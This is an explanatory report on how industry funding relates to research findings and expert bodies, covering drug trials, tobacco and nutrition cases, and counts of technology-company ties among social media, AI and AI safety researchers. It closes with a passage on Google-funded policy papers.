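In all of these models, there is also a right answer that experiments can reveal, so they apply most directly to factual disputes, such as whether an app harms teenagers' sleep. Whether a company should need parents' consent is partly a question of values, and no number of trials would bring researchers to agree on it. A company could still fund only the ethicists who think consent is unnecessary, or quote only them to legislators. The models give a reason to expect this to work, but they don't cover ethical judgments.

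### Data, computing power and silence

People who study a technology company often need data that only the company can provide. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most social media companies gave researchers wide access to their data in the mid-2010s, then cut it back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts on its platforms, and X, formerly Twitter, has ended affordable access for academics.

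When a company does grant access, the terms can limit what a study can find. Researchers typically have to delete any post that the company has removed, so a study of hateful posts will undercount them. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenage users. The laboratories may not ask which specific posts the teenagers saw, so however good their work is, they cannot find out whether posts about dieting, for instance, did harm.

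Computing power can create a similar dependence, because a university that wants to run experiments on large AI models may need a company's servers. Critics of industry influence accept such help too. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), two members of the team disclose that their research centre at the University of Washington has received funding and cloud-computing credits from Microsoft. These credits don't pay salaries, but they can determine which experiments a laboratory can run.

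An outsider would see research concentrate wherever a company opens its data and decline when access ends. Unlike people engaged in motivated reasoning, the researchers may know exactly what they are missing and say so in their papers.

Dependence can also keep people quiet. Researchers without official access to a platform's data can scrape public posts, meaning collect them with automated tools. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers with access may hesitate to publish scraped data for fear of losing that access. Scraping also carries legal risks. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech on the platform. X also told some researchers to delete data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. These cases show that the fear is reasonable, but they don't show how many researchers have held something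 back because of it.

In public, self-censorship looks like the sincere misunderstanding that Sinclair described. An anonymous survey could distinguish them, because people who censor themselves should be more critical when nobody can identify them, while people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief should give the same answers as they do in public. If researchers became more critical after retiring or losing their access, that would also suggest self-censorship, although they might have learned something new.

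### How funded researchers become gatekeepers

Money that helps researchers publish also helps them become editors, peer reviewers and conference organisers. People in these posts influence the work of colleagues who have never taken a company's money. An editor may prefer the kind of study she was trained to do, and if a company's grants helped that kind of study spread, her preference extends the company's influence even if she isn't thinking about the company.

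There is some evidence of this pattern in social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) looked for disclosable ties, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal's rules require authors to report it. At a group of prominent journals, 34 per cent of the academic editors who handled social media papers had at least one such tie, compared with 21 per cent of the authors.

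The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between editors and authors. The team searched published CVs as well as public records for editors, and the public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which an editor had company funding. A search of the authors' CVs would presumably have found more ties among them. Even a real gap would not show that company money had made anyone an editor, because companies may prefer to work with researchers who are already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first.

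Outsiders can't see most of this influence. They can count the financial ties on an editorial board, but few of them ever see the papers its members rejected.

### Selection or influence?

A correlation between funding and opinion does not prove that the funding changed anyone's opinion. Critics often draw that conclusion when they find that researchers with company money are more favourable to the company than researchers without it. In the worked example, the funded laboratories find harm in 20 per cent of their studies and the unfunded ones in 60 per cent, yet the money has changed nobody's views. A survey would produce the same figures if all 100 laboratories had started at 60 per cent and the grants had pushed 50 of them down to 20.

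One way to tell selection from influence is to check what researchers thought before they were funded. If their views were already favourable, selection is the better explanation. If they softened soon after the first grant, influence becomes more likely. But timing can mislead, because someone who hopes for a grant may soften before applying, and someone may change position after a grant because of new evidence.

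A view that never changes can also be a sign of influence. Winkle changed his mind about the heart drugs when he looked harder at their side effects, and Morganroth did not. Morganroth may have had good reasons, but he might also have changed his mind sooner without the companies' support. Settling this would require comparing him with similar researchers who saw the same new evidence but had no company money, rather than comparing his own views before and after the funding.

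The experiment on forensic experts avoided these problems by assigning people to sides at random. Companies do not award grants at random and have little reason to start. Where a company has more good applicants than grants, researchers could compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed out. That would remove much of the difference in prior views, though the company's ranking might still favour friendlier applicants.

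Selection and influence can also affect the same people. A company may choose a sympathetic researcher, and working for the company may then make it easier for that researcher to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not say whether company ties had shifted the interests of social media researchers or companies had picked people whose interests already suited them. The distinction matters for the remedy, because training researchers to resist bias would not address selection, while changing who distributes the money could reduce both selection and influence.

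Winkle's cancelled contracts show how selection can turn into pressure on experts' views. The companies only stopped paying for work they did not want, but any colleague who heard about it could work out that changing their mind might lose them contracts too.

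## What has industry money done to expert bodies in medicine and other fields?

The best measurements of the funding effect come from medicine. Most clinical trial reports name the funder, and trials of similar drugs tend to address similar questions, so researchers can sort the trials by funder and compare the results. They have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Medicine's professional societies, the closest parallel to the ACM, have received much less scrutiny.

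### Drug trials

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The latest version, from 2017, covers 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

The reviewers found that sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these risk ratios, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well, are 1.17 to 1.37 and 1.19 to 1.51. If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results and conclusions, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and about 67 would have favourable conclusions. The reviewers could pool only four papers on side effects, and the interval there (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide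 to support any conclusion.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them or reporting all planned outcomes. They were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checklists for bias miss whatever skews sponsored research.

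A trial can pass every item on such a checklist and still favour the sponsor. Medical Xpress (2017), in a news report on the review, lists the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions among the possible causes. For example, a company might run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, which is some direct evidence of spin.

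Some of the gap may not come from sponsors' influence. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, whereas independent researchers may test a drug because they doubt it works. The reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the ratios can't separate selection from influence.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92 per cent) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80 per cent) funded partly by industry. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, and the most-cited trials probably have favourable results more often than other trials.

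### Reviews of passive smoking

Drug trials produce numbers that researchers cannot easily ignore. Writers of review articles have more freedom because they decide how much weight to give each study. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or the study's hypothesis.

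Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero allowed for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the tobacco tie predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If one in eight independent reviews found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives about 12.6 to 1, so about 93 in 100 reviews by authors with tobacco ties would find no harm. The estimate is imprecise (16.4 to 476.5), but even the bottom of that range would mean about 70 in 100. The drug-trial example, with 50 favourable studies in 100 against 64, has an odds ratio of less than 2.

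Passive smoking does cause disease, so Barnes and Bero's study is a rare funding study in which we know which group was wrong. It is less clear why that group was wrong. Barnes and Bero counted an author as tied to the industry if he had taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored, and they drew some of the articles from a database of symposium proceedings. A tobacco company could have produced the same pattern by inviting speakers who already agreed with it, without changing anyone's mind. Still, peer review made no detectable difference, which is bad news for readers who hoped it would filter out partisan articles.

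The pattern has continued in other tobacco research. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers by industry-affiliated authors, 76 per cent drew conclusions that served the industry, and none drew conclusions unfavourable to it.

Lisa Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review and the main study of medical associations. Others can check the figures, but this evidence comes from fewer researchers than the number of papers suggests.

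### Leaders of medical associations

*Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry* (Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues, 2020) used Open Payments, a government database of what drug and device companies pay doctors, to check 328 board members of ten American associations. Nine of the associations each covered a costly area of disease, and the tenth was the general American College of Physicians. Of the 328 board members, 235 (72 per cent) had financial ties to industry in the year they served, the four years before or the year after.

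The payments came to almost $130 million. About $105 million was for research, and most of that went to academic institutions where a board member was leading the study. Consulting fees, hospitality and similar payments made up about $25 million. Among leaders with any ties, the median was $518,000 at the American Society of Clinical Oncology and $212 at the American Psychiatric Association. One board member of the American College of Physicians had received $147 in four years.

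These figures don't show whether the payments affected the associations' positions. The payments went to individuals and their employers, not to the associations, and board members rarely write their association's treatment guidelines. Moynihan and colleagues checked 28 guidelines for concern about overdiagnosis and overtreatment, and found it stated in six and implied in four more. They did not test whether associations whose leaders received more industry money were less likely to raise it, and they called for research on the connection.

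Clinical guidelines are the positions of medical bodies that most affect patients. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which conflicts of interest were associated with favourable recommendations, with a risk ratio of 1.26. That is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for trial results, but the confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is also compatible with no difference. The best direct evidence on whether money influences medical bodies' positions is therefore only suggestive.

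Conflict-of-interest rules often fail to keep industry money from the people who write guidelines. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 41 organisations reported a rule that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued at least one guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to companies.

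### The dietitians and their sponsors

The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics has about 100,000 members, certifies American dietitians and advises the government on food policy. Outsiders know more about its dealings with sponsors than about most societies' because one of its presidents, Donna Martin, corresponded through a public school district in Georgia. This let US Right to Know, a campaign group, use the state's open-records law to obtain more than 80,000 pages. *The corporate capture of the nutrition profession in the USA* (Carriedo, Pinsky and colleagues, 2022) analyses those documents. One member of the research team works for US Right to Know.

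The documents leave little doubt that the money was substantial. Companies gave the charitable foundation of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics $15 million between 2009 and 2015, and from 2011 to 2014 they supplied about a third of its revenue. The Academy also owned shares in PepsiCo and Nestlé. The Academy's reply, *Inaccuracies in US Right to Know Article* (2022), puts sponsorship at less than 9 per cent of the Academy's own funding and food companies at less than 3 per cent of its investments, which an outside firm manages. In a letter to *The Washington Post*, the Academy said that just over 10 per cent of the foundation's 2022 revenue came from companies. Both sets of figures can be right, since they cover different years and two separate bodies.

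The emails also show that officers worried about how the money would look. Before the foundation announced a partnership with the food company Kraft in 2015, staff warned that it might alienate members. The board went ahead anyway, critics took the deal as an endorsement of Kraft's processed cheese slices, and the board dropped it after an outcry. One director, who thought the members deserved a hearing, added, "please, let's not announce Monsanto any time soon", referring to a sponsorship by the agricultural company. She understood the objection, so Sinclair's remark does not describe her. It could apply more literally to another director, Milton Stokes, who drew a salary from Monsanto while he tried to align its agenda on sustainable diets with the Academy's. It is unclear from the emails whether the salary had shaped his views.

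The evidence on the Academy's public positions is weaker. Carriedo and colleagues report that in 2017 the president of the National Dairy Council, a funder, complained to the Academy's chief executive about its paper on vegetarian diets and brought up the council's funding. The chief executive wrote that she "resented the correlation of the sponsorship". Carriedo and colleagues present this alongside the Academy's retraction of an earlier version of the paper and its publication of a new one that they say does not mention specific animal foods. But the retraction came in 2015 and the new version in 2016, so a complaint in 2017 cannot have caused either, as Shanley (2022), the Academy's president, pointed out to the journal. She added that the revised paper mentions animal products in several places.

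An episode over genetically modified food is more telling. In 2017 three directors discussed a draft report by an Academy task force that they thought would amount to criticism of some sponsors' products. According to Carriedo and colleagues, they tried to hold it back until after a board meeting about corporate funding. If that is right, money affected the timing of the report, though the emails do not show that it changed the content. In 2015 the Academy had also asked the government to reconsider its recommended salt limit, and two years later it joined a federal campaign to cut salt in school meals. One director thought this was "talking out of both sides of our mouth". The two positions were inconsistent, but the Academy had cited research for the earlier one, and Carriedo and colleagues report no request from a sponsor.

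Butler, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *Concerns about the ‘corporate capture’ of The Academy article*, objected that another team coding the same emails would probably reach different findings, and noted that US Right to Know has large donors of its own. In *Authors’ response to the letter*, Carriedo, Pinsky and colleagues (2023) said they had written only that corporate ties "may" or "might" have influenced decisions, but the original article also states that corporations "interfered with AND position papers". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the team interviewed nobody, worked mainly from one officer's correspondence, and had no similar society without sponsors for comparison.

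### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1954 American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected the public's health. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies privately accepted the findings. John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies set up a research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that sugar companies had founded a similar body in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director.

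Distinguished scientists advised the council, which helped it look respectable. In 1986 it announced that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that these figures were true and that much of the research was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic biology of cancer. Some went to studies that might shift the blame away from smoking, including research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung disease. The people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive.

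The council's grants were also useful in court. Jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. In its proposed findings for its case against the industry, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) discussed the lawyers' choice of "special projects" and the preparation of witnesses under the same heading.

Few of the grants concerned smoking and disease. Anyone with a list of them could have noticed this, but the reason was in the companies' own files. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on internal tobacco documents to 1995, and lawsuits brought out many more of these documents. A 1998 settlement dissolved the council, and a 2006 court ruling barred the American companies from rebuilding it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.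 In that ruling, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had lied to the public for 50 years. "They suppressed research," she wrote, as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

The tobacco companies knew what smoking did, so their conduct was deceit. Many of the scientists they funded did honest work on other questions. Sinclair's remark describes neither group well. The council is a better example of selection and agenda steering by funders.

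### How far the tobacco comparison carries

Abdalla and Abdalla retold this history to compare it with technology companies' funding of academics, which they also tried to count. They concede that the analogy is "polarizing and imperfect". They write that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. They also say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, because no litigation has made the companies' files public.

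Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, since their first readers in computing had been defensive and had trusted peer review to catch any bias. The choice is candid but risky, because people recoil from tobacco money on the grounds that smoking kills, and a reader can carry that feeling over to a grant for privacy research without learning anything about the grant. Their reply on peer review is good. Medicine had peer review too, and Barnes and Bero's figures suggest that it did not help.

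A funding effect would also mean something different for technology, because technology has benefits. Studies that cleared cigarettes of causing disease were wrong, but a study that finds video calls help isolated people may well be right, and a company could pay for a hundred accurate studies like it. Counting favourable papers would then exaggerate the bias in each one, though the company might still be steering researchers away from its less attractive products.

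No trial can settle an ethical judgment as one settled the question of the heart drugs. Researchers could still copy Barnes and Bero's method. Assessors who did not know who wrote the articles could classify articles on targeted advertising as favourable or critical, and someone else could then compare the authors' funding. That would measure how far funded and unfunded authors differed, but would not show which group had judged badly.

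Outsiders also know far less about technology companies' motives than about tobacco companies'. Some documents have leaked, including papers described by Bak-Coleman and colleagues that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had hidden research on risks to children, while Meta said that any deletions were to protect minors' privacy. Those papers concern the work of Meta's own staff. No archive like the tobacco industry's shows how technology companies choose the outside scholars and societies they support. The lack of such an archive is not evidence of a hidden plan, but it doesn't rule out a plan, since the public had not seen the tobacco files before 1995 either.

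Food may be a closer comparison to technology than tobacco is. *The perils of ignoring history* compares the conduct of large food and tobacco companies but acknowledges that their products and industries differ in important ways. People need food, and food companies sell some things that dietitians would recommend and some that they would not, much as a technology company may offer both a useful map and an intrusive advertising system. In the Academy's emails, the clearest signs of sponsors' influence concerned what officers announced and when, so a researcher who scored only the published position papers would have missed them.

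## How much technology-company money reaches researchers who study technology's effects?

Technology has no equivalent of Open Payments, the American database of company payments to doctors. Researchers have to piece together the ties between technology companies and professors from acknowledgements, CVs and company announcements. These sources show who received support but seldom how much, so researchers have counted people and papers rather than dollars.

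### Social media research in leading journals

The most detailed count covers social media research. In January 2026, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported on 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. They searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, each of which owns a social media platform. They counted company funding, employment and joint research with company employees as ties. A paper counted as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

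The team found that 49 per cent of the papers had disclosable ties, plus or minus about six points. Only 20 per cent had a visible link to a company, whether in an author's listed employer, a competing-interest statement or the acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

The authors may not have been hiding anything. In an October 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues blamed lax habits in the field. They came across several authors who named a company as a funder and declared no competing interests in the same paper, which someone trying to conceal a tie would be unlikely to do.

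Only 21 per cent of the authors had an industry tie, most often to Meta (14 per cent), then Google (8), Microsoft (6) and X (1). The figure for papers is much higher because one tied author is enough for a paper to count as tied, and the papers averaged at least four authors each. If a fifth of researchers have ties and they join teams of four at random, about 60 per cent of the teams will include at least one of them. So it could be accurate to report both that half the papers have industry ties and that four-fifths of the authors have none.

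The support went mainly to a small group. The team counted "company-years", so an author supported by two companies for three years each would have six. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79 per cent of the total, or about ten company-years each, compared with 0.3 for everyone else. Some of this concentration is inevitable because most authors had no ties. If the 21 per cent with ties had all had equal amounts, the top tenth would still have held almost half the total. A year of joint work with a Meta employee also counts the same as a year on a large Meta grant, so the measure shows who had long relationships with companies but not who received the most money.

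Researchers with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The team concluded that few fully independent researchers regularly publish research about social media in top journals. This may be partly because people who write more papers work with more people, some of whom are probably company employees. Even so, an editor or legislator who wants a prominent expert with no ties to these four companies will have few to choose from.

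Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, in citations, news coverage and policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not say whether that was due to exclusive data, company publicity, the authors' standing or something else.

### What the figures leave out and what they include

Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and employment was fairly rare, so the 49 per cent does not measure funding alone. A sociologist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher two years ago counts as tied, even if she never received money from Microsoft and her new paper is about Twitter. The team argues that research on a competitor's product would also warrant disclosure. That is a reasonable basis for a disclosure rule, but her position is very different from that of Sinclair's salaried man. Collaboration can still create dependence, because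 it may give a researcher data that she could not get otherwise.

Funding, collaboration and employment appeared in similar proportions in the papers that disclosed their ties and in those that did not. The data therefore do not support the explanation that authors disclose money but don't think of joint work as a competing interest.

The count is too low in other ways. Public records miss unrestricted gifts, consulting fees, shares and seats on boards, and the list of companies omits ByteDance, which created TikTok. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded them. The number of tied authors can't simply be multiplied by seven, because many of the missing grants probably went to people already counted as tied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a rougher comparison in their 2025 paper. Meta's research blog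 listed more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests under-reporting but doesn't measure it, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some grants lead to no paper.

Outsiders cannot check which papers counted as tied because the team did not release its data, explaining that it could not adequately disguise the individuals involved. The team did check every funding and employment tie against a second source. It also disclosed its own ties, including Jevin West's role on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money.

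The boldest claim is that about 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. Journals rarely reveal who reviewed a paper, so the team had to estimate reviewers' ties. It found 82 named reviewers on 49 of the papers, and about 30 per cent of these reviewers had ties recent enough to disclose. It then assumed that each paper with no known tie had two anonymous reviewers, each with a 30 per cent chance of having one. The chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or about 51 per cent. The team put the number of papers with ties through authors or editors at 194. Adding 51 per cent of the remaining 101 gives about 245 out of 295, or 83 per cent. The published figure is 79.9 per cent, with a range of 74 to 85, so this arithmetic does not quite reproduce it.

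The estimate has bigger weaknesses. Reviewers who agree to be named may have more or fewer ties than those who stay anonymous. The count of 194 papers with author or editor ties may also be partly an estimate. The team identified academic editors for only 167 papers and found author or editor ties on 66 per cent of those, and 194 is 66 per cent of all 295. Only the 49 per cent for authors clearly rests on the full set. The team describes the other fifth of the papers as independent of industry influence, which implies that the 80 per cent were not. But a tied reviewer who sharpened a critical paper would count the same as one who softened it.

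Academics who work with technology companies have objected to this research. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher on the team, writes that some asked the team to tone it down, while others complained that the comparison with tobacco is unfair or that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers. None of the objections O'Connor chose to report disputes the counts. The point about friends at Meta may well be true, but the team argues that companies can skew a field through the work of honest people.

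### More research on users than on platforms

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also asked which subjects attracted company ties. They sorted the papers into five groups by the works each paper cited, since papers with similar references usually concern similar subjects. They named the groups misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Three groups had ties at about the overall rate of 49 per cent, as expected if companies had no preference. Papers on misinformation sharing had more ties than expected, and papers on platform dynamics had fewer.

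The papers with more ties tended to describe experiments on people sharing false headlines, which, like the research on nudges, treat users' behaviour as the main problem. This is the pattern one would expect from agenda steering. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but each paper received about half as many citations from other scientists. That is consistent with companies having increased the amount of research that scientists found less interesting, though citations are a crude measure of interest.

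One other explanation is that false news was one of the public's main complaints about social media after the 2016 American election, and a company under pressure to respond would naturally pay for research on it. The team also accepts that it cannot separate selection from influence here.

The "platform dynamics" group probably includes papers on how information spreads between accounts as well as papers on what a company's algorithm promotes, because the words that set the group apart concerned the structure and dynamics of networks. The shortage of ties is therefore good evidence about the group as a whole but weaker evidence about research on platform design.

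The steering explanation does not easily account for the mental health papers. Proof that Instagram harms teenagers would be very damaging to Meta, yet company ties were about as common among these papers as in the whole collection. Perhaps companies preferred to support reassuring work on the subject rather than avoid it. The team could not test this because it had classified the papers by topic, not by findings.

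### The Grey Hoodie figures, recomputed

Critics of the industry often cite an earlier count of professors. For the Grey Hoodie Project in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They reported that 52 per cent of the professors whose funding they could establish had received such money. Among those who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, the figure was 58 per cent.

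Both percentages leave out everyone whose websites gave too little information, and that was a large group.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known | Funded, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

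The last column gives the lowest share consistent with these data, because it counts everyone whose funding is unknown as unfunded. If all of them had received company money, the shares would be between 71 and 74 per cent. At least 77 of the 267 computer scientists and at least 19 of the 49 ethics authors therefore had company funding at some point, but the data do not show that a majority of either group did.

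The method probably inflates the published percentages. One mention of a Google award on an otherwise sparse website is enough to classify a professor as funded, while a professor with no award can only count as unfunded if the CV looks complete. Many unfunded professors with sparse websites would therefore have counted as unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla also treated published CVs as comprehensive, but some professors presumably leave grants out, which would lower the percentages.

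In the table, the company-funded share of ethics authors is 58 per cent, which is higher than for computer scientists in general but the same as for professors who work on AI. The reason may be that companies fund a lot of AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics. Funding is known for only 33 ethics authors, so a few more or fewer grants would have moved their figure by several points.

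Abdalla and Abdalla set no time limit, so a small award from Intel twenty years ago counts as much as a current grant from Google. The old award would not count under the disclosure rules that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used. Abdalla and Abdalla's broader measure adds doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics authors (97 per cent) had a financial association with one of the companies, or 65 per cent of all 49 ethics authors. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, so he would also count as associated, although he wrote a severe criticism of company money.

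The four departments are among the richest in the world, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against extending their results to all academics. In the same project, they examined 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* about the social effects of AI and found that 10 (59 per cent) had an author with past financial involvement with the companies. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas appear to present the same figure as a finding about papers in top AI journals. Neither *Nature* nor *Science* is an AI journal, and 17 commentaries are far too few to describe a field.

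### Three measures of industry's part in AI research

Gnewuch and Ruas's own sample was much larger, at 49,811 papers presented at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They identified funders using a database that extracts their names from acknowledgements. About 10 per cent of the papers acknowledged company funding, and 51 per cent acknowledged only public or non-profit funding. The company share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Despite the paper's title, these figures cover any company that funded research, not only the largest technology companies.

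Counts based on where authors work give higher figures. Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28 per cent of 58,687 papers on natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, had at least one author who worked for a company of any kind. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was more than a third in 2024. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, it was 35 per cent over the whole period, compared with 18 per cent at workshops.

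A third count covers two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier team's finding that the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13 per cent in 2008–09 to 47 per cent in 2018–19.

These results differ mainly because they measure different things. Company employees seldom thank their employer for a grant, so a count of acknowledgements probably misses many papers that company staff wrote. A count of affiliations would miss a professor whose laboratory runs on Google's money but employs nobody from Google. Anyone who quotes 10 per cent or 47 per cent as "industry's share of AI research" should say which measure they mean.

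Most of these papers are also about building AI systems, not judging their effects. An engineer who publishes a better translation program has a stake in its success, but readers can test the program. The figures are more useful as a sign of how common company ties have become among the people who train and hire researchers who study AI's effects, and who review their work.

Company-funded papers are cited more here too. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Some of the difference may come from papers that introduce useful tools. Thousands of researchers cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning software library, because they use the software.

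### AI safety research

Nobody seems to have repeated the Grey Hoodie count for AI ethics with newer data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent study, but it concerns AI safety. It covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of the papers, about a third, and the universities 795. That share may not hold for AI safety research as a whole, because Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions.

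Company researchers concentrated on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended, and on testing models, mostly before release. University researchers produced most of the work on ethics and bias. To compare the two groups on particular risks, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of a wider set of generative AI papers for keywords, and divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. In total, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, or about 2.3 to 1. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation. At the same ratio the companies would have had about 23, but they had 8.

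The pattern does not hold for every awkward subject. On factual and coding errors, including hallucinations (false statements), universities published 28 papers and companies 24, about twice the companies' expected share. Such errors are embarrassing, but customers notice them, so companies have a strong reason to fix them. The eight risk areas in the search together accounted for 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers, a modest gap. The counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that describe the same problem in other words. Strauss and colleagues are right that both groups wrote little about how people use these systems after release, but their figures give only limited support to the idea that company researchers avoid whatever might hurt sales.

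Company researchers depend on their employers for a salary in the way Sinclair described. The university researchers' position is less clear, because Strauss and colleagues did not check whether they received grants or free computing power. The study found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, but noted that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 70 per cent in 2020. A doctoral student who hopes for one of those jobs may have more to lose by criticising a company than a tenured professor with a grant from it. She would still count as independent in all of these studies unless she had another tie.

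## Have technology companies been shown to influence the scholars and institutes they fund?

Emails, drafts and insiders' accounts can sometimes show how a company used its ties to scholars and institutes, which counts of grants and co-authored papers cannot. Such evidence has become public in several disputes since 2017, and in most of them the company or a scholar involved has given a different account.

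### Google's policy papers

In July 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit group, published a database of academic papers that it linked to Google funding. The accompanying report, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017), covered 330 papers from 2005 to 2017 on subjects that matter to Google's business, such as antitrust, privacy and copyright. For 54 per cent of the papers, Google had funded an author directly, and the rest had an author at an organisation that Google funded. In 65 per cent of the papers, the authors did not disclose the funding.

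The project also reported that authors with direct funding failed to disclose it in 26 per cent of cases. If that means 26 per cent of all 330 papers, nearly half of the directly funded papers did not mention Google's money. If it means 26 per cent of only the directly funded papers, the figures don't add up, because the remaining undisclosed papers (about 169) would outnumber all the indirectly funded ones (about 152).

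Google-funded papers on antitrust peaked in 2012, while American and European regulators were investigating the company. The project saw this as a sign that Google paid for scholarship when it needed support. But law professors also write about investigations because they are in the news. The project's chart counts only Google-funded papers, so it doesn't show whether unfunded papers peaked in the same year. If they did, the timing would be weak evidence of such a strategy.

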